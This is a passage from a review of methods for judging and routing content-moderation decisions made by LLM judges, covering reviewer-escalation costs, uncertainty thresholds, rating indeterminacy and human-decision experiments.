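The reported saving is too large because the cost formula credits each caught error twice. It leaves out the cost of the error and then also subtracts it, so a system that sent only the errors to reviewers would have a negative cost, even though it still had to pay the reviewers. If each error counts once, using the trained score costs about $123, barely less than the $127 for never escalating, while using the simple score costs about $219. An error costs about $0.85 and a review about 64% as much, so a review is worth its cost only when the label is more than 64% likely to be wrong. Neither of the two posts at 0.6 would meet that threshold.

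The warning codes are more directly relevant to disagreement. The language model can return one code when evidence is missing, such as an absent transcript, and another when the policy doesn't cover the case. Bachar and colleagues propose sending cases with missing evidence to senior reviewers and using the uncovered cases to revise the policy. Revising the policy makes sense when people disagree because a rule is vague, a problem Nakamura and colleagues largely fixed by rewriting the instructions. But the codes depend on the model's own judgment of what is wrong, and it used them in fewer than 5% of cases.

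How sure a system should be before it acts alone depends on the use. *Black-box Uncertainty Quantification Method for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wagner, Desmond and colleagues, 2024) suggests a lenient threshold for content filtering, where there are many items and few reviewers, and a strict one for medical or legal judgements. The paper tests its uncertainty score only by checking whether judgements with low uncertainty tend to match the human label, which is enough for choosing such a threshold.

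### Choosing a judge when several ratings are defensible

Before relying on an LLM judge, a company usually checks how often it agrees with people. Those people typically have to pick one rating even if they find two defensible. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) show that forcing this choice can lead the company to favour the wrong judge, in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (first titled *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*).

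In an invented example, people and two judges rate one comment many times. People who would accept either rating choose "not toxic" when they have to pick, while judge B chooses "toxic".

| | Accept only "toxic" | Accept only "not toxic" | Accept either | Choose "toxic" when forced | Accept "toxic" at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40% | 20% | 40% | 40% | 80% |
| Judge A | 40% | 60% | 0% | 40% | 40% |
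| Judge B | 40% | 20% | 40% | 80% | 80% |

When people must pick one rating, judge A matches them perfectly and judge B is off by 40 points. But judge B is closer to people on which ratings are defensible. If a site hides comments that at least half of people would accept calling toxic, it will make the right decision using judge B and the wrong one using judge A.

Guerdan and colleagues compared nine commercial models as judges on 11 rating tasks. They used the judges to decide which outputs to block and to estimate how many outputs had a given property. Judges chosen by ordinary agreement did up to 31% worse than judges chosen by how closely they matched people on which ratings were acceptable. For the fluency of summaries, one common measure ranked GPT-3.5 Turbo first, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the best estimate of how many summaries were fluent. Choosing GPT-3.5 Turbo added 28 percentage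 points to the error in that estimate.

The size of these effects is uncertain because the data contained only people's forced choices. Guerdan and colleagues had to assume how many people would also have accepted another rating, and tried values in the range they had measured for the models. The blocking decisions also depend on which ratings people accept, so a measure based on accepted ratings has a built-in advantage. A site that acts on forced choices would have less reason to switch to such a measure.

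They recommend giving raters a clearly defined "maybe" option or letting them tick every rating they find defensible. Ticking several ratings would also show when a rater is torn, which a single vote hides. Collecting both kinds of rating on about 100 items worked almost as well as having them for every item. If only forced choices exist, KL divergence from the human shares to the judge's shares was often the best measure. It is also a proper scoring rule, which helps when each item has few votes.

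### Whether people decide better

All of these experiments score methods on stored labels, so they can't show what a moderator would do with an uncertainty score. In *From Calibration to Collaboration*, Devic, Srinivasan and colleagues (2025) argue that scores meant for human users should be judged by whether they improve those users' decisions. They reviewed 40 uncertainty methods and the 22 benchmarks that at least two of the papers used. Only one benchmark, AmbigQA, deliberately included aleatoric uncertainty, and none involved decisions with serious consequences.

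Devic and colleagues want experiments that compare people who get a model's advice with an uncertainty score, people who get the advice alone, and people who get no advice. Better calibration may not help in such a test. In one experiment they cite, which did not involve language models, people did better with uncalibrated advice than with calibrated advice. They accept that ECE and the Brier score may still be useful when a system decides for itself when to abstain. Their criticism therefore applies less to Jung and colleagues' thresholds than to an uncertainty score shown to a moderator.

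Experiments with people are slow and expensive, but Devic and colleagues argue that failed systems cost more. Their example is a hospital tool for detecting sepsis that performed poorly once deployed. Because of how it was implemented, staff trusted it so little that they tried to keep it out of their decisions. The example supports testing a tool with its users before deployment, but it isn't about uncertainty scores.

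For divided items, the experiment could be small. Some moderators would read that there is a 60% chance that most readers find a post offensive, and others would read that 60% of readers find it offensive. The first group should ask for additional ratings more often. If both groups acted alike, separating the two kinds of uncertainty would do little for moderators, even if the estimates were accurate. A system that routes posts automatically could still use the estimates.
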